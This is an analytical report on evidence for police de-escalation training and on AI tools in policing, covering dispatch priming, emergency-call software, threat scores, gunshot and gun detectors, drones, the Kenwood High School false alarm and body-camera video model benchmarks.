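In Virginia Beach, McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned officers to a communication course, then had observers score body-camera footage (*Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*). The trained officers communicated better but used force just as often, which is the most awkward result for anyone designing a system to coach officers' speech. The researchers conclude that good communication is less strongly linked to force than trainers assume, and they advise departments to look for other ways to reduce force. In *Does De-Escalation Training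 Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, Nix gives a co-author's explanation: force is rare, and it also depends on the threat, the person's behaviour, department policy and the kinds of calls officers answer.

The small number of officers may partly explain the disappointing results. At Chicago's rate, 294 officers would record about eleven uses of force a month, and a 20% fall would remove about two. Ordinary monthly variation could easily hide a change that small, as it could in a trial of an AI tool. It could also have hidden a reduction in force in Tempe, where injuries to the public fell sharply even though the total amount of force did not.

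Size is a less convincing explanation for the result in Cincinnati, where the department trained 893 officers in a course adapted from ICAT and neither force nor injuries changed. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that long gaps between sessions weakened the training, but Sit-D also had gaps of several weeks, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Cincinnati study also wasn't randomised, so it could have missed an effect. Even so, designers can't assume that borrowing the contents of a successful course will reproduce its results.

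Trials of other kinds of police training measured different things, so their results need careful reading. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of a 40-hour course in procedural justice, which means giving people a say, treating them neutrally and respectfully, and showing trustworthy motives. The trial covered 120 high-crime street blocks in Tucson, Cambridge and Houston. It involved only 28 officers, half of them randomly assigned to the full course.

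Observers who rode along with the officers, without knowing which had taken the course, saw more respectful behaviour and much less disrespect from the trained officers. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their blocks fell 14% relative to the other blocks. Residents of their blocks became less likely to say that police used too much force, relative to residents of the other blocks, but their view of the police as a legitimate authority did not change.

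The trial by Weisburd and colleagues is good evidence that an intensive course can make officers more respectful, but its evidence about force is weak. They did not report how much force officers used, only what residents believed about it. In Houston, the researchers had to replace doorstep interviews with phone calls because of the pandemic, and only 109 people answered the second survey, compared with 277 for the first. Untrained officers also did roughly half of the policing on the trained officers' blocks.

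The North Yorkshire trial provides no evidence about force, though its null result could easily be counted as a failure of de-escalation training. In *Effectiveness of a training program for police officers* (2017), Scantlebury, Fairhurst and colleagues randomly divided twelve police stations in the north of England into two groups. Mental-health professionals gave 249 officers from six of the stations a day's training. The main measure was the number of incidents that police responded to, up to six months later. The estimate was 8% lower for the trained stations, but the margin of error ran from 39% lower to 38% higher. It isn't obvious why training the officers who answer calls should reduce the number of calls within months.

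The trial did find a change in record-keeping. Incidents handled by the trained stations had 41% higher odds of being tagged as related to mental health, and a specialist who checked 100 incidents thought police were failing to tag some that should have been tagged. A system trained on old records would reproduce those gaps. It could also mistake better recording at one station for more mental illness in the area.

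### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly all the figures for force come from police reports, and a course that changes how officers think about force may also change what they write down. Louisville's count left out simple control holds unless someone was hurt or said they were. The count would therefore fall if officers replaced punches with holds, which most people would welcome, but also if they used the same force as before and reported it as a hold. Injuries are harder to leave out of a report, and both ICAT trials found that injuries to the public fell by about a quarter, which suggests that the fall in force was real. Chicago's injury figures give less support. Officers recorded fewer injuries to the public, but the result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, and the number of people alleging an injury did not fall.

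Spillover between officers probably made the measured effect of Sit-D smaller than the true one. Trained and untrained officers served on the same shifts and often attended the same calls, and the department's records attributed each use of force to every officer involved. A trained officer who calmed an encounter would therefore improve an untrained partner's record too.

The evidence also comes from few places, mostly American cities whose police leaders were willing to take part in a trial. Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers* summarises an exception, a 2025 stepped-wedge trial of redesigned safety training in an English force. The trial suggests that training can reduce force where few officers carry guns, although the course covers personal safety in general rather than de-escalation alone.

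None of the American trials can show whether training prevents shootings, because shootings are too rare. Chicago had 20 lethal-force incidents among more than 2,000 officers in a year, so detecting a change would require a trial across many departments. It is reasonable to hope that officers who use less force overall will also shoot fewer people, because shootings often follow the same hurried decisions as other uses of force. This is an inference, without shooting data to support it.

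### Practising with simulators and AI role-players

Simulators let researchers study shooting decisions that are too rare to measure on the street. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviews 15 studies that tracked people's eyes during such decisions. In a Dutch experiment, 36 officers faced a video suspect while a small cannon could fire plastic pellets at their legs. The threat of pain raised the share of unarmed suspects they shot from about 12% to 18%. They made these mistaken shots about 80 milliseconds faster than correct ones, and the stress did not noticeably change where they looked. The researchers concluded that the officers expected a gun and fired before checking.

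Some of this can be trained. In a 2021 experiment by Martaindale, 87 participants who were not yet experienced officers spent 20 minutes practising on a screen. One group sorted guns from harmless objects in pictures and then in videos, with immediate feedback, while the other group identified letters. In a test afterwards, the gun group averaged 0.48 errors and the letter group 1.34, and the gun group did not take longer to decide. They had learned to look directly at the object instead of judging it from the corner of the eye.

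Heusler and Sutter (2022) used live ammunition and gave German police cadets 90 minutes of training in watching a suspect's hands and hips, keeping the gun low until they had confirmed a threat, and keeping both eyes open. These cadets improved their decisions in the shooting scenarios more than cadets who had ordinary firearms practice (34% against 12%). Two later German trials with similar training made both cadets and experienced officers faster. Those trials could not show an improvement in judgment, because the participants already made almost no mistakes in the scenarios without a threat.

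In another Dutch trial, which divided 57 officers among several kinds of practice and a comparison group, three weeks of realistic exercises did not reduce mistaken shootings under threat. Practice improved the officers' aim, but they still tended to expect a gun. All of these experiments were confined to the laboratory or firing range, so they did not measure whether training reduced mistaken shootings on patrol.

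AI role-players would let officers practise the earlier part of an encounter, when they are still talking. Human actors are expensive, and a filmed scenario can branch in only a few directions. A language model, a program trained to generate text, can answer whatever the officer says. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) set out to make such role-players small enough to run on a portable device like a virtual-reality headset. They note that an earlier prototype took more than four seconds to reply, which is a long delay in a heated exchange.

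The researchers collected about 5,000 videos of police encounters from YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, and used software with human checks to select 1,500. The conversations average 18 minutes and total 285,887 turns of speech. The researchers trained small models on most of the transcripts to generate the civilian's side of the conversation, then tested them on 150 held-out encounters. They measured how closely the replies matched what the real civilian said, and had people and another AI model judge how realistic the replies were. The best small model beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger general-purpose Google model that newer models have since overtaken.

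This is progress towards a convincing role-player, but it does not show that officers improve, because Hasan and colleagues did not test officers after practice or measure force on the street. In the test, the model always received the real officer's next line. A trainee will say other things, and the value of the training depends on whether the simulated person calms down when the trainee does well and gets angrier when the trainee does badly. A role-player that calmed down at the wrong moments would teach bad habits. Engel and Cherkauskas report that virtual reality matched live actors for building crisis-response skills in one study, but its effect on de-escalation in the field remains untested.

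The videos also overrepresent tense encounters, because people are more likely to post a dramatic arrest than a dull one, and Hasan and colleagues kept only encounters with enough tension. An officer who practises only on such videos might come to expect trouble. Sit-D's designers avoided this by mixing harmless scenarios with dangerous ones, and anyone building an AI role-player should do the same.

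### The behaviours worth supporting

Lists of recommended behaviours tend to be similar. The National Policing Institute recommends recognising a crisis, building rapport, and using distance and cover to create time. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, adds staying calm and thinking critically about other tactics. ICAT teaches nearly all of this, but some of the courses that failed did too. Tempe's PATROL, for example, stands for planning, assessment, time, redeployment, other resources and lines of communication, which is almost a summary of ICAT.

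The trials tested whole courses, so nobody knows how much any single habit contributed, but the evidence is better for some habits than for others. In Virginia Beach, officers talked better but did not use less force. In Chicago, officers considered more explanations and also used less force, which makes considering more explanations a stronger candidate than talking better. Both large ICAT trials support using time and distance, which also helps with the other habits because an officer needs time to reconsider what she is seeing.

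Officers also seem to have room to improve how they use distance. Engel and Cherkauskas cite a study of more than 1,300 use-of-force reports from Oklahoma City, in which supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90% of incidents. Officers often talked from a safe position but rarely moved back or disengaged, which they generally considered unsuitable for the situation. They may often have been right. Still, a system that only checks whether an officer "tried de-escalation" would record a yes for almost every incident.

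For the officer in the garden, this favours prompts about her position and her assumptions, such as "second car one minute away" or "caller did not see a knife", over prompts that suggest what to say. When the man doesn't answer, it would help her to know that he hasn't slept for three days and may not be able to understand her, since she might otherwise take his silence as refusal. The camera-view exercise also suggests that messages should describe what a camera could record, such as "he has not answered", rather than offer interpretations such as "non-compliant".

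The timing of the system's messages should also follow the training. ICAT's pause is for moments when pausing is safe, and Sit-D trains officers to make the most of the time they have rather than simply to slow down. None of these trials supports urging caution while a man is running at the officer. A warning of a weapon at that point could even strengthen the expectation that led the Dutch officers to fire before they had checked.

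All of this assumes that an on-screen prompt can achieve some of what a training course does, which the training trials did not test. Officers in Chicago practised coming up with other explanations until they could do it quickly. A screen that supplies an explanation might help during a call but leave the officer no better at finding one without it, and reading it takes attention away from the man. It may be safer to use the system between calls, where the training evidence is most relevant. Skills and attitudes faded within months of training, and few supervisors did much to reinforce them. A system could replay a recent call that ended quietly, pause when the man fails to answer, and prompt the officer to suggest what else his silence might have meant.

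## Deciding what officers are told before they arrive

The Sit-D course in Chicago taught officers to doubt their first explanation of what they see. On many calls the dispatcher supplies that explanation before the officer sees anything. The officer on her way to the garden has only "male, mental health, possible knife" to go on, and she may picture a man with a knife during the six minutes before she arrives.

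### The dispatch priming experiment

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, measured how much a line like that can matter. What officers hear on the way shapes how they interpret the person they meet, an effect he calls dispatch priming. For *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, he ran 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the set-up. The officers came from 18 agencies in two US states and had an average of 11 years' experience. Each stood alone with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard a dispatch about a possible trespass, in which a stranger was walking round a house and looking in at the windows.

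A control group of 100 heard nothing more. The others also heard an update, chosen at random. Half of them heard that the man "appears to be holding a gun", and half that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone". A man who fitted the description then appeared on the screen, facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand. About half the officers saw him point a phone at them as if to film, and the rest saw him point a handgun.

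| Update the officers heard | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

Wrong information more than doubled the rate of mistaken shootings, and correct information cut it by about four-fifths. Each figure for the phone is based on only about 50 officers, but chance is very unlikely to produce differences this large. The size of the effect on the street is less certain, because the scenario forced officers to decide quickly, while a real officer behind a car might be able to wait.

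Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun. He offered this as an observation, not a measured result, and the results for the gun look reassuring. If the observation holds up, an officer wrongly told that a man is unarmed is in more danger than one told nothing.

Taylor puts the mistakes down to confirmation bias, the habit that Sit-D tries to break. He doesn't think officers simply protect themselves when in doubt. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a university press release, he points out that good information greatly improved their decisions, which would not happen if they always assumed the worst.

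Adding a hedge such as "possible" or "unconfirmed" to a dispatch update may not be enough to prevent dispatch priming. The update in Taylor's study already included the hedge "appears to be", and most of the officers who heard it shot a man holding a phone.

Officers also may not hear about a caller's doubts. In Cleveland in 2014, a man phoned the police about someone pointing a gun at people in a park, and told the call-taker that the gun was "probably fake" and the person probably a juvenile. The officers never heard either remark. One of them shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had an airsoft pistol, within two seconds of arriving.

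There is also some evidence from ordinary calls. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) quotes research by Jessica Gillooly on calls about mental health or public assault. Officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code such a call as high priority if the call-taker had done so. Officers and call-takers could agree simply because a call was serious. To account for this, Gillooly relied on the fact that each call goes to whichever call-taker is free, and some call-takers rate calls as riskier than others do.

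In Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, Taylor says that dispatchers have to pass on a report of a weapon. He advises officers to approach, where they can, from positions that give them time to assess the scene themselves. Designers can also work on improving the quality of the report.

### AI in the emergency call centre

Companies now sell software that analyzes emergency calls. Axon, which makes Tasers and body-worn cameras, launched Axon 911 in April 2026 after buying two call-handling companies, Prepared and Carbyne. The software takes in the caller's voice, texts and sometimes live video. According to Prepared's *Axon 911* (2026), it transcribes the call as it happens, translates more than 70 languages, and picks out names, places, vehicles and weapons. It then writes a summary that goes into the dispatch system and on to the officers. Axon (2025)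 also describes an assistant that can read call details aloud to officers through their body cameras as they drive.

Prepared fairly points out that today's officer works from "a summary of a summary", because the call-taker types a version of the call and the dispatcher reads out a version of that. The company proposes a single platform with no handoffs, so that nothing is lost between the caller and the officer. But mistakes also reach the officer unchanged. If the software enters "knife" in the weapons field based on the sister's guess, her doubt is lost at the first step, and there is no dispatcher retyping the line who might question it.

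Neither Prepared's announcement nor the trade report *Axon 911 Unlocks Faster, Smarter Emergency Response* gives an error rate for the weapons field or any evidence about the use of force. Having more than 1,000 partner agencies in 49 states shows only that agencies want Prepared's AI, though the company cites the number as proof that the AI works.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found substantial errors in every machine transcript it examined, often in names and pronouns. A wrong pronoun could lead officers to believe the wrong person has a knife. The study also casts doubt on whether a human check will reliably catch such errors. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested 12 speech-to-text models on 480 recordings of the kind of conversation a bystander has with a medic before the ambulance arrives. A model's error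 rate over a whole conversation was often a poor guide to whether it got the symptoms right. Because a figure like "95% of words correct" can hide important errors, a buyer should ask how often the software gets weapons, people and addresses right, and how often it keeps a "not" or an "I think".

Motorola Solutions (2026) instead offers to stream live call audio to officers. This lets officers hear the hesitation in the sister's voice, but it also gives a driver one more thing to listen to.

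These tools are spreading, though mostly for routine work. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 people who work in emergency communications. Respondents thought AI should start with routine jobs such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Police in Boulder, Colorado, are doing roughly that, with an Axon-powered agent for their non-emergency line (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). Even this use is contested in Onondaga County, New York, where the call centre workers' union has sued to stop the county from using AI to answer some non-emergency calls (*Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026).

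### Hazard flags and threat scores

Dispatch systems also store warnings about people and places. After an incident, someone enters a note such as "resident hostile to police", and the system shows it whenever a later call comes from that address. The officer gets a few words, often without a date. Agencies rarely publish how many of these notes are wrong, but a note can clearly become wrong when the resident moves and it stays attached to the address. In Seattle in 2021, a man died of a heart attack while ambulance crews waited outside for a police escort because of a warning about a previous tenant.

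The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, recommends regularly updating stored addresses, mental health information and family contacts. It also recommends that agencies keep police investigators from accessing sensitive data that people shared to get a non-police response. Families who fear that a diagnosis will end up in a criminal file may stop mentioning it, which would leave responding officers unaware of it.

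A threat score compresses this material further. The best-known example is Beware, which Intrado sold to American police. When a call came in, Beware searched arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media, then rated the person or address green, yellow or red. Justin Jouvenal described its use in Fresno, California, in the *Washington Post* in January 2016. Intrado kept the formula secret, so the police didn't know what caused someone to be rated red. At a public hearing, a councillor asked the police chief to look him up. The councillor was rated green but his house was rated yellow, possibly because of someone who used to live there.

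Intrado published no test of whether people rated red were more dangerous than those rated green, and the only evidence of how the ratings affected police use of force is one anecdote from Fresno. Officers answering a domestic violence call there got a red warning about a man who had a firearms conviction, so they called in a negotiator, and the man surrendered. The rating may have helped, but knowing about the conviction would have justified the same precaution, and an officer could have asked how long ago it was. A red warning with no explanation could just as easily have sent officers to the door with guns drawn. Fresno's police chief said at the time that he wanted the colours turned off.

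### Gunshot detectors

Acoustic gunshot detectors alert police to possible gunfire without a phone call. In ShotSpotter, the most widely used system, microphones on rooftops and poles pick up a bang, software calculates its location from when the sound reached each microphone, and a human reviewer decides whether to send police an alert. Officers get a map location and a shot count, usually within about a minute.

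The company advertises 97% accuracy, but that figure depends on police reporting its mistakes, and an officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether anyone fired a gun there. Chicago's Office of Inspector General found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Some of the other alerts were surely real, since people who fire guns tend to leave, so neither figure is the true accuracy. The lower one is more relevant to an officer deciding how to approach someone near the map point, because on about nine responses in ten she will find nothing to confirm the alert.

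The inspector general also found that some officers cited an area's history of alerts as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. That person might have had no connection to the alerts.

Evidence on force comes from individual cases. In January 2024, Chicago officers answering a ShotSpotter alert fired at and missed a teenager who was setting off fireworks. This looks a lot like dispatch priming, with fireworks instead of the phone in Taylor's study. A correct alert can also end badly. In March 2021, officers responding to a real shooting in Chicago chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo, who had a gun. One of them fatally shot him less than a second after he dropped it, as he was raising his hands.

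### Drones that arrive first

A drone can show police a scene before officers arrive, so they don't have to rely on the caller's report alone. Police in Chula Vista, California, began flying drones to emergency calls in 2018. A pilot at headquarters flies the drone to the address, and officers watch the video on their phones or hear the pilot describe it. The department's favourite example is a call about a man waving a gun outside a taco shop. The drone arrived first, the pilot saw the man light a cigarette with the object, and officers approached knowing that it was probably a lighter.

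This is the reverse of dispatch priming, and the most hopeful case among these tools, because officers get correct information while they still have time to use it. But it is a single account from the department that runs the programme, and the case that drones reduce force still rests largely on accounts like it. A drone's camera can't show what is in someone's pocket, and a pilot who has heard "gun" can be biased by it just as an officer can. A man who is already shouting at someone who isn't there may react badly to a drone hovering over the garden. Civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union also object that a drone films every home it passes on the way to a call.

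Axon says its command software can go further and send a drone based on an AI classification of the call. If the classification is wrong, sending a drone does less harm than sending armed officers, as long as someone tells the officers what the drone footage shows.

### Kenwood High School

In October 2025, a gun detector at a Maryland school gave a false alarm, and armed police came even though people had corrected the mistake within two minutes. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera video for guns. At Kenwood High School, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside with friends after football practice and eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times, and The Baltimore Banner reported what people did.

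| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an image of Allen. Omnilert's own reviewers think it looks like a gun and forward it within seconds. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative look at the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal, who hasn't noticed the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who phones the local precinct because it is after hours. |
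| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". |

In November 2026 Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to their complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn. They handcuffed all four, who are Black, and searched them. As they left, one officer told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." The officers had driven to the school without seeing the alert image. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several looked at it afterwards and agreed that it looked more like a bag.

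The detector's mistake was a common one because guns outside schools are so rare. The state's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded needed the police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). So fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags needed the police. Not all the rest were errors, since some showed replica guns. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the number of flags, but a student injured in a 2025 school shooting in Nashville alleges that Omnilert already missed the gunman's pistol there.

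A system like this depends on human review, and at Kenwood the review worked. The failure came at 7:17, when an alert that three people had cancelled eleven minutes earlier was passed on by phone. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, fifteen people received the alert, five from the schools and ten from the police department. The cancellation came in a separate text message. The principal opened the link in the first text, watched the video and enlarged the picture, and a person doing that on a phone could easily miss a new message. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and learned of the cancellation only after speaking to the police.

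The principal's oversight is understandable, but the police's handling of the call is harder to excuse. A representative of the police department had helped to cancel the alert, yet neither the school's officer nor the precinct seems to have checked with that person in the six minutes before the first car arrived. The message had also changed by then. The software had produced a picture of something in a boy's hand, but the officers received "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no picture, source or time.

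Omnilert told Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, that "the process functioned as intended". That is true of events up to 7:06. A designer has to count the phone call as part of the process, because it sent armed officers to four teenagers.

Allen's family suspect that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and ignores race. But a detector that ignores race could still make more mistakes with dark hands or in poor light, and only a test could rule that out. Allen's grandfather also asks whether the principal would have raised the alarm about white students, which no audit of the software could answer.

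### Writing a better message

At Kenwood and in Taylor's simulator, officers received a conclusion without the means to judge it. The system could instead send the observation and its source. In the garden call, "possible knife" would become "Caller has not seen a knife. One is missing from the kitchen. 7:42 p.m." An officer who reads that can ask the dispatcher to phone the sister back and find out whether the knife has turned up.

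Nobody has shown that this wording leads to fewer mistaken shootings than "appears to be holding a gun". An inexpensive test would be to repeat Taylor's experiment with another group of officers who are told that the caller saw something dark in the man's hand and couldn't tell what it was. A designer should run that test before trusting the wording, and should measure how long those officers take to fire when the man does have a gun.

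Uncertainty is most useful to an officer when the message includes the reason for it. "70% likely" gives her nothing to check, and according to the Kenwood lawsuit, the software there put the probability of a gun at 90%. "Camera image, poor light, no person has confirmed it" is vaguer but shows her what is missing. The message should also include the age of the information. A flag on an address should show the date of the incident and the name of the person it concerns, and should expire unless somebody renews it. The message should be short because she is driving, and it should open with what she needs to choose where to stop and whether to wait.

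Corrections need more care than the original message, because people cling to what they heard first. At Kenwood, the alert and its cancellation were separate texts. A single live record would be safer, because anyone who opened the picture at 7:17 would have seen "cancelled 7:06" across it. Someone could still describe the picture over the phone, so the police dispatcher also needs to look up the alert before sending anyone, and officers on the way should have to acknowledge a cancellation. Human dispatchers have the same problem without AI. WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, reports on a lawsuit alleging that a call stayed coded as a shooting, with eight police units assigned to it, after the caller had phoned back to correct it.

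Sending alerts to fewer people also helps. Charles County, Maryland, uses the same software but alerts only its security team, whose director told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts". But a real alert could go unseen if those few people are busy. Holding every alert until someone has reviewed it also delays the response. The review at Kenwood took two minutes, which is a long time in a real shooting. A reasonable compromise might be to send officers immediately but tell them the reason only after the review.

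### Sending someone else

Better information early in the call can also change who is sent. In June 2020, Denver's STAR program began sending a mental health clinician and a paramedic, without police, to some calls about distress, intoxication and trespassing. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne evaluated the program's first six months in *Science Advances* in 2022. STAR handled 748 calls in that time, and none led to an arrest. Reports of the minor offences it targeted fell 34% in the eight precincts it served, compared with the rest of the city, and violent crime did not rise.

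Part of that fall occurred because a clinician who takes a man to a shelter doesn't file a report for trespassing. Dee and Pyne argue that this doesn't explain all of it, since reports also fell during hours when the van wasn't operating. The study did not measure police use of force. Officers can't use force on a call they don't attend, so some reduction is likely, but STAR took calls with no sign of a weapon or violence, where officers seldom use much force anyway.

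A team may also take over fewer calls from police than it appears to. In Eugene, Oregon, supporters of CAHOOTS, a crisis service that began in 1989, often said it handled 17% of the city's police calls. Eugene's police department estimated that the calls officers would otherwise have attended made up only 5% to 8% of the city's total, because many of the service's other calls were requests for a lift or a welfare check. The police have an interest in the lower figure, but there is a real difference between the calls a service handles and the calls it takes over from police. The service ended in Eugene in 2025, when money ran short.

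Most crisis teams don't go to calls that mention a weapon, so prompting the call-taker to ask the sister whether she saw the knife could affect who is sent. If she never saw one, and then finds it in the sink, a crisis team may be able to go. EENA, the European emergency number association, has piloted tools that give call-takers hints during calls. But the prompt could lead the call-taker to send an unarmed clinician to a man who does have a knife, so the software should suggest the question and leave the choice of responder to the call-taker. If the knife is still missing, the clinician could go with the police and wait behind the second car until the officers can see the man's hands.

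## Recognising weapons and actions on live video

The clinician behind the second car is waiting until the officers can see the man's hands. An officer's body-worn camera points roughly at his hands, so software that interprets its video might detect sooner whether he is holding a weapon. Companies already sell gun detectors for fixed cameras, and in October 2026 Axon announced software that scans live body-camera video for signs of trouble. Few of the people it monitors will be holding a weapon, so even with a small error rate, most of its weapon alarms would be false.

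### From frames and sound to "weapon out"

In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) explain each step of a system they developed with police in Rochester, New York. The system is for reviewing recordings, but a live one would need much the same steps.

The software cuts a recording into 30-second windows that overlap by five seconds, so that an event on a boundary still has some context around it. From each window it keeps the sound and one frame per second, out of the roughly 30 that a body-worn camera records.

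The remaining frames and the sound go into a multimodal model, which accepts pictures, sound and text together. The model converts small patches of each picture and short slices of sound into numbers. Training adjusted the model until certain patterns in those numbers went with words like "knife" or "handcuffs", without anyone giving it definitions of those objects.

The model also receives written instructions to report only what it can see or hear. For each window, it fills in a form with a description, a transcript, a score for how unusual the window is, and yes-or-no fields such as "has_weapon" and "weapon_drawn". A "weapon out" alert would be the model's best guess at one of these fields. In a live system, the guess would usually come with a score, and the software would send the alert when the score passed a threshold somebody had chosen.

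Many commercial gun detectors are simpler and search individual frames for shapes that resemble guns. This is faster but ignores sound and most of what happened beforehand. According to TechSpot, the American company ZeroEyes trained its detector on images of more than 100 types of firearm.

### Why body-worn footage is hard

A knife in the garden would be tiny on the video. If the camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 120-degree view, a 20-centimetre knife fifteen metres away would be about 12 pixels long, with a blade about two pixels wide. At three metres the knife would be about 60 pixels long, but by then the man could reach the officer in a second.

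The camera also moves with the officer's chest, and if she raises a gun in both hands, her arms may block the view. Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, had people label 428 ten-second windows from 15 Rochester incidents. In 19% of the windows, the picture was too dark, blurred or obstructed to tell whether the officer was indoors, outdoors or in a car. A third of those unclear windows contained fast, irregular movement, compared with 8% of the clear outdoor ones. The picture therefore tends to be worst when an officer is most likely to be struggling with someone.

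Keeping one frame per second makes this worse. A man who runs fifteen metres in three seconds appears in about three frames, and a hand can go into a pocket and come out again between two of them. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026) sampled 359 one-minute clips from Chicago at the same rate. The team, which included Axon staff, found that models often overlook important details in chaotic footage. In one clip, the model's first summary described an officer chasing a man, firing a Taser and struggling with him against a parked car. It mentioned other officers, whom a system advising on force must not miss, only after a follow-up question about them.

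Sometimes the camera doesn't show a person's hands, and a better model can't fix that. Two people labelled 500 windows of Rochester footage for Keita and colleagues. One marked 34 as impossible to assess and the other marked 23, but the system's three categories didn't include that option. A designer should make "can't see his hands" a separate answer from "no weapon", since an officer could easily take silence from the system to mean that the person's hands are empty.

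Rare events also make accuracy figures misleading. Srbinovska and colleagues trained a simple model that classified the level of movement correctly in 88% of test windows, but a program that always answered "routine" would score about 81%, because 81% of all the labelled windows were routine. They also cite earlier work showing that models often do worse on footage from another department, a new camera or a different mounting angle. A vendor's test in one city may therefore be a poor guide to performance in another.

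### Tests on police footage

The largest public test is EgoPolice, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania released in July 2026. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes 185 hours of public video from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers tested 12 models. On one-minute clips, the best models identified what was happening about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%.

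*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled with high-risk actions like "Weapon Out". That label refers to the officer's weapon, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can spot a gun in a suspect's hand. CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates police technology, describes holster sensors that detect when an officer draws a gun and notify dispatch without any video, although they can't detect whether the officer then points or fires it.

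EgoPolice tested general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. It tested no commercial police product, so a vendor can fairly object that the 77% doesn't describe its software, but should then have to publish a figure for its own software. Chung told Princeton Engineering that even 95% accuracy would not be good enough for real-world use.

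*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026), a British pilot of newer models, compared four complete systems on 27 public recordings from 16 UK police forces, totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to transcribe the speech and list events of 16 types, such as Taser use or an assault on an officer, with their start and end times.

| System | Event F1 | Events unsupported by the video | Speech given to the wrong speaker |
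|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own hybrid, with GPT-5 | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

Event F1 combines the share of reported events that were correct with the share of real events that the system found. If both shares were 63%, the F1 would be 63. A reported event counted as correct if it had the right label and overlapped the real event for at least 30% of the time the two covered together. For example, if an officer used a Taser from second 10 to second 20 and the system reported it from second 15 to second 25, the two would overlap for 5 of 15 seconds, or 33%, which is enough.

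The second measure is the share of reported events that the recording doesn't support. Another AI model judged which events were unsupported, and it agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 sample events. A real event reported with the wrong label or time lowers the F1 but doesn't count as unsupported. Unsupported events are more worrying because an officer might act on something that never appeared in the recording.

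Mistakes about who is speaking would matter in the garden too. The best system got only 5.7% of words wrong, but it missed more than a quarter of the speech or attributed it to the wrong kind of speaker. If the officer's partner shouts "I'll shoot" and the software attributes the words to the man, it will report a threat he never made, even if it transcribes every word correctly.

Even the best system's F1 score fell to 49.7 on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise. Nemotron had the worst results overall. It was also the only general-purpose model tested that a police force could run on its own computers, which is a problem for departments whose rules forbid sending footage outside.

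Most of the recordings came from news outlets, so severe incidents are overrepresented, and some models may have been trained on the footage. Mustafa and Husain also give no separate results for each event type. Eight recordings show someone with a knife, hammer or similar weapon, but readers can't tell from the published scores how often the systems recognised one.

The same paper describes KnifeHunter, which UK forces already use to match photographs of recovered knives to a catalogue. It scored 86.5 out of 100 on moderately difficult photographs but 65.3 on hard ones, with odd angles, extreme lighting or partly hidden knives. The knives in these photographs are still and officers can safely take another picture, which may not be possible during a live incident.

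### Errors across groups

There appear to be no published error rates by race or skin tone for weapon detection on body-worn video. Mustafa and Husain chose not to label the apparent race of people in the recordings, partly for privacy, and warn that finding no disparity is therefore not evidence that none exists.

The evidence on speech recognition is better. A 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues found that five companies' systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the gap may remain. A designer would need to measure it again using street recordings that include local accents and shouting.

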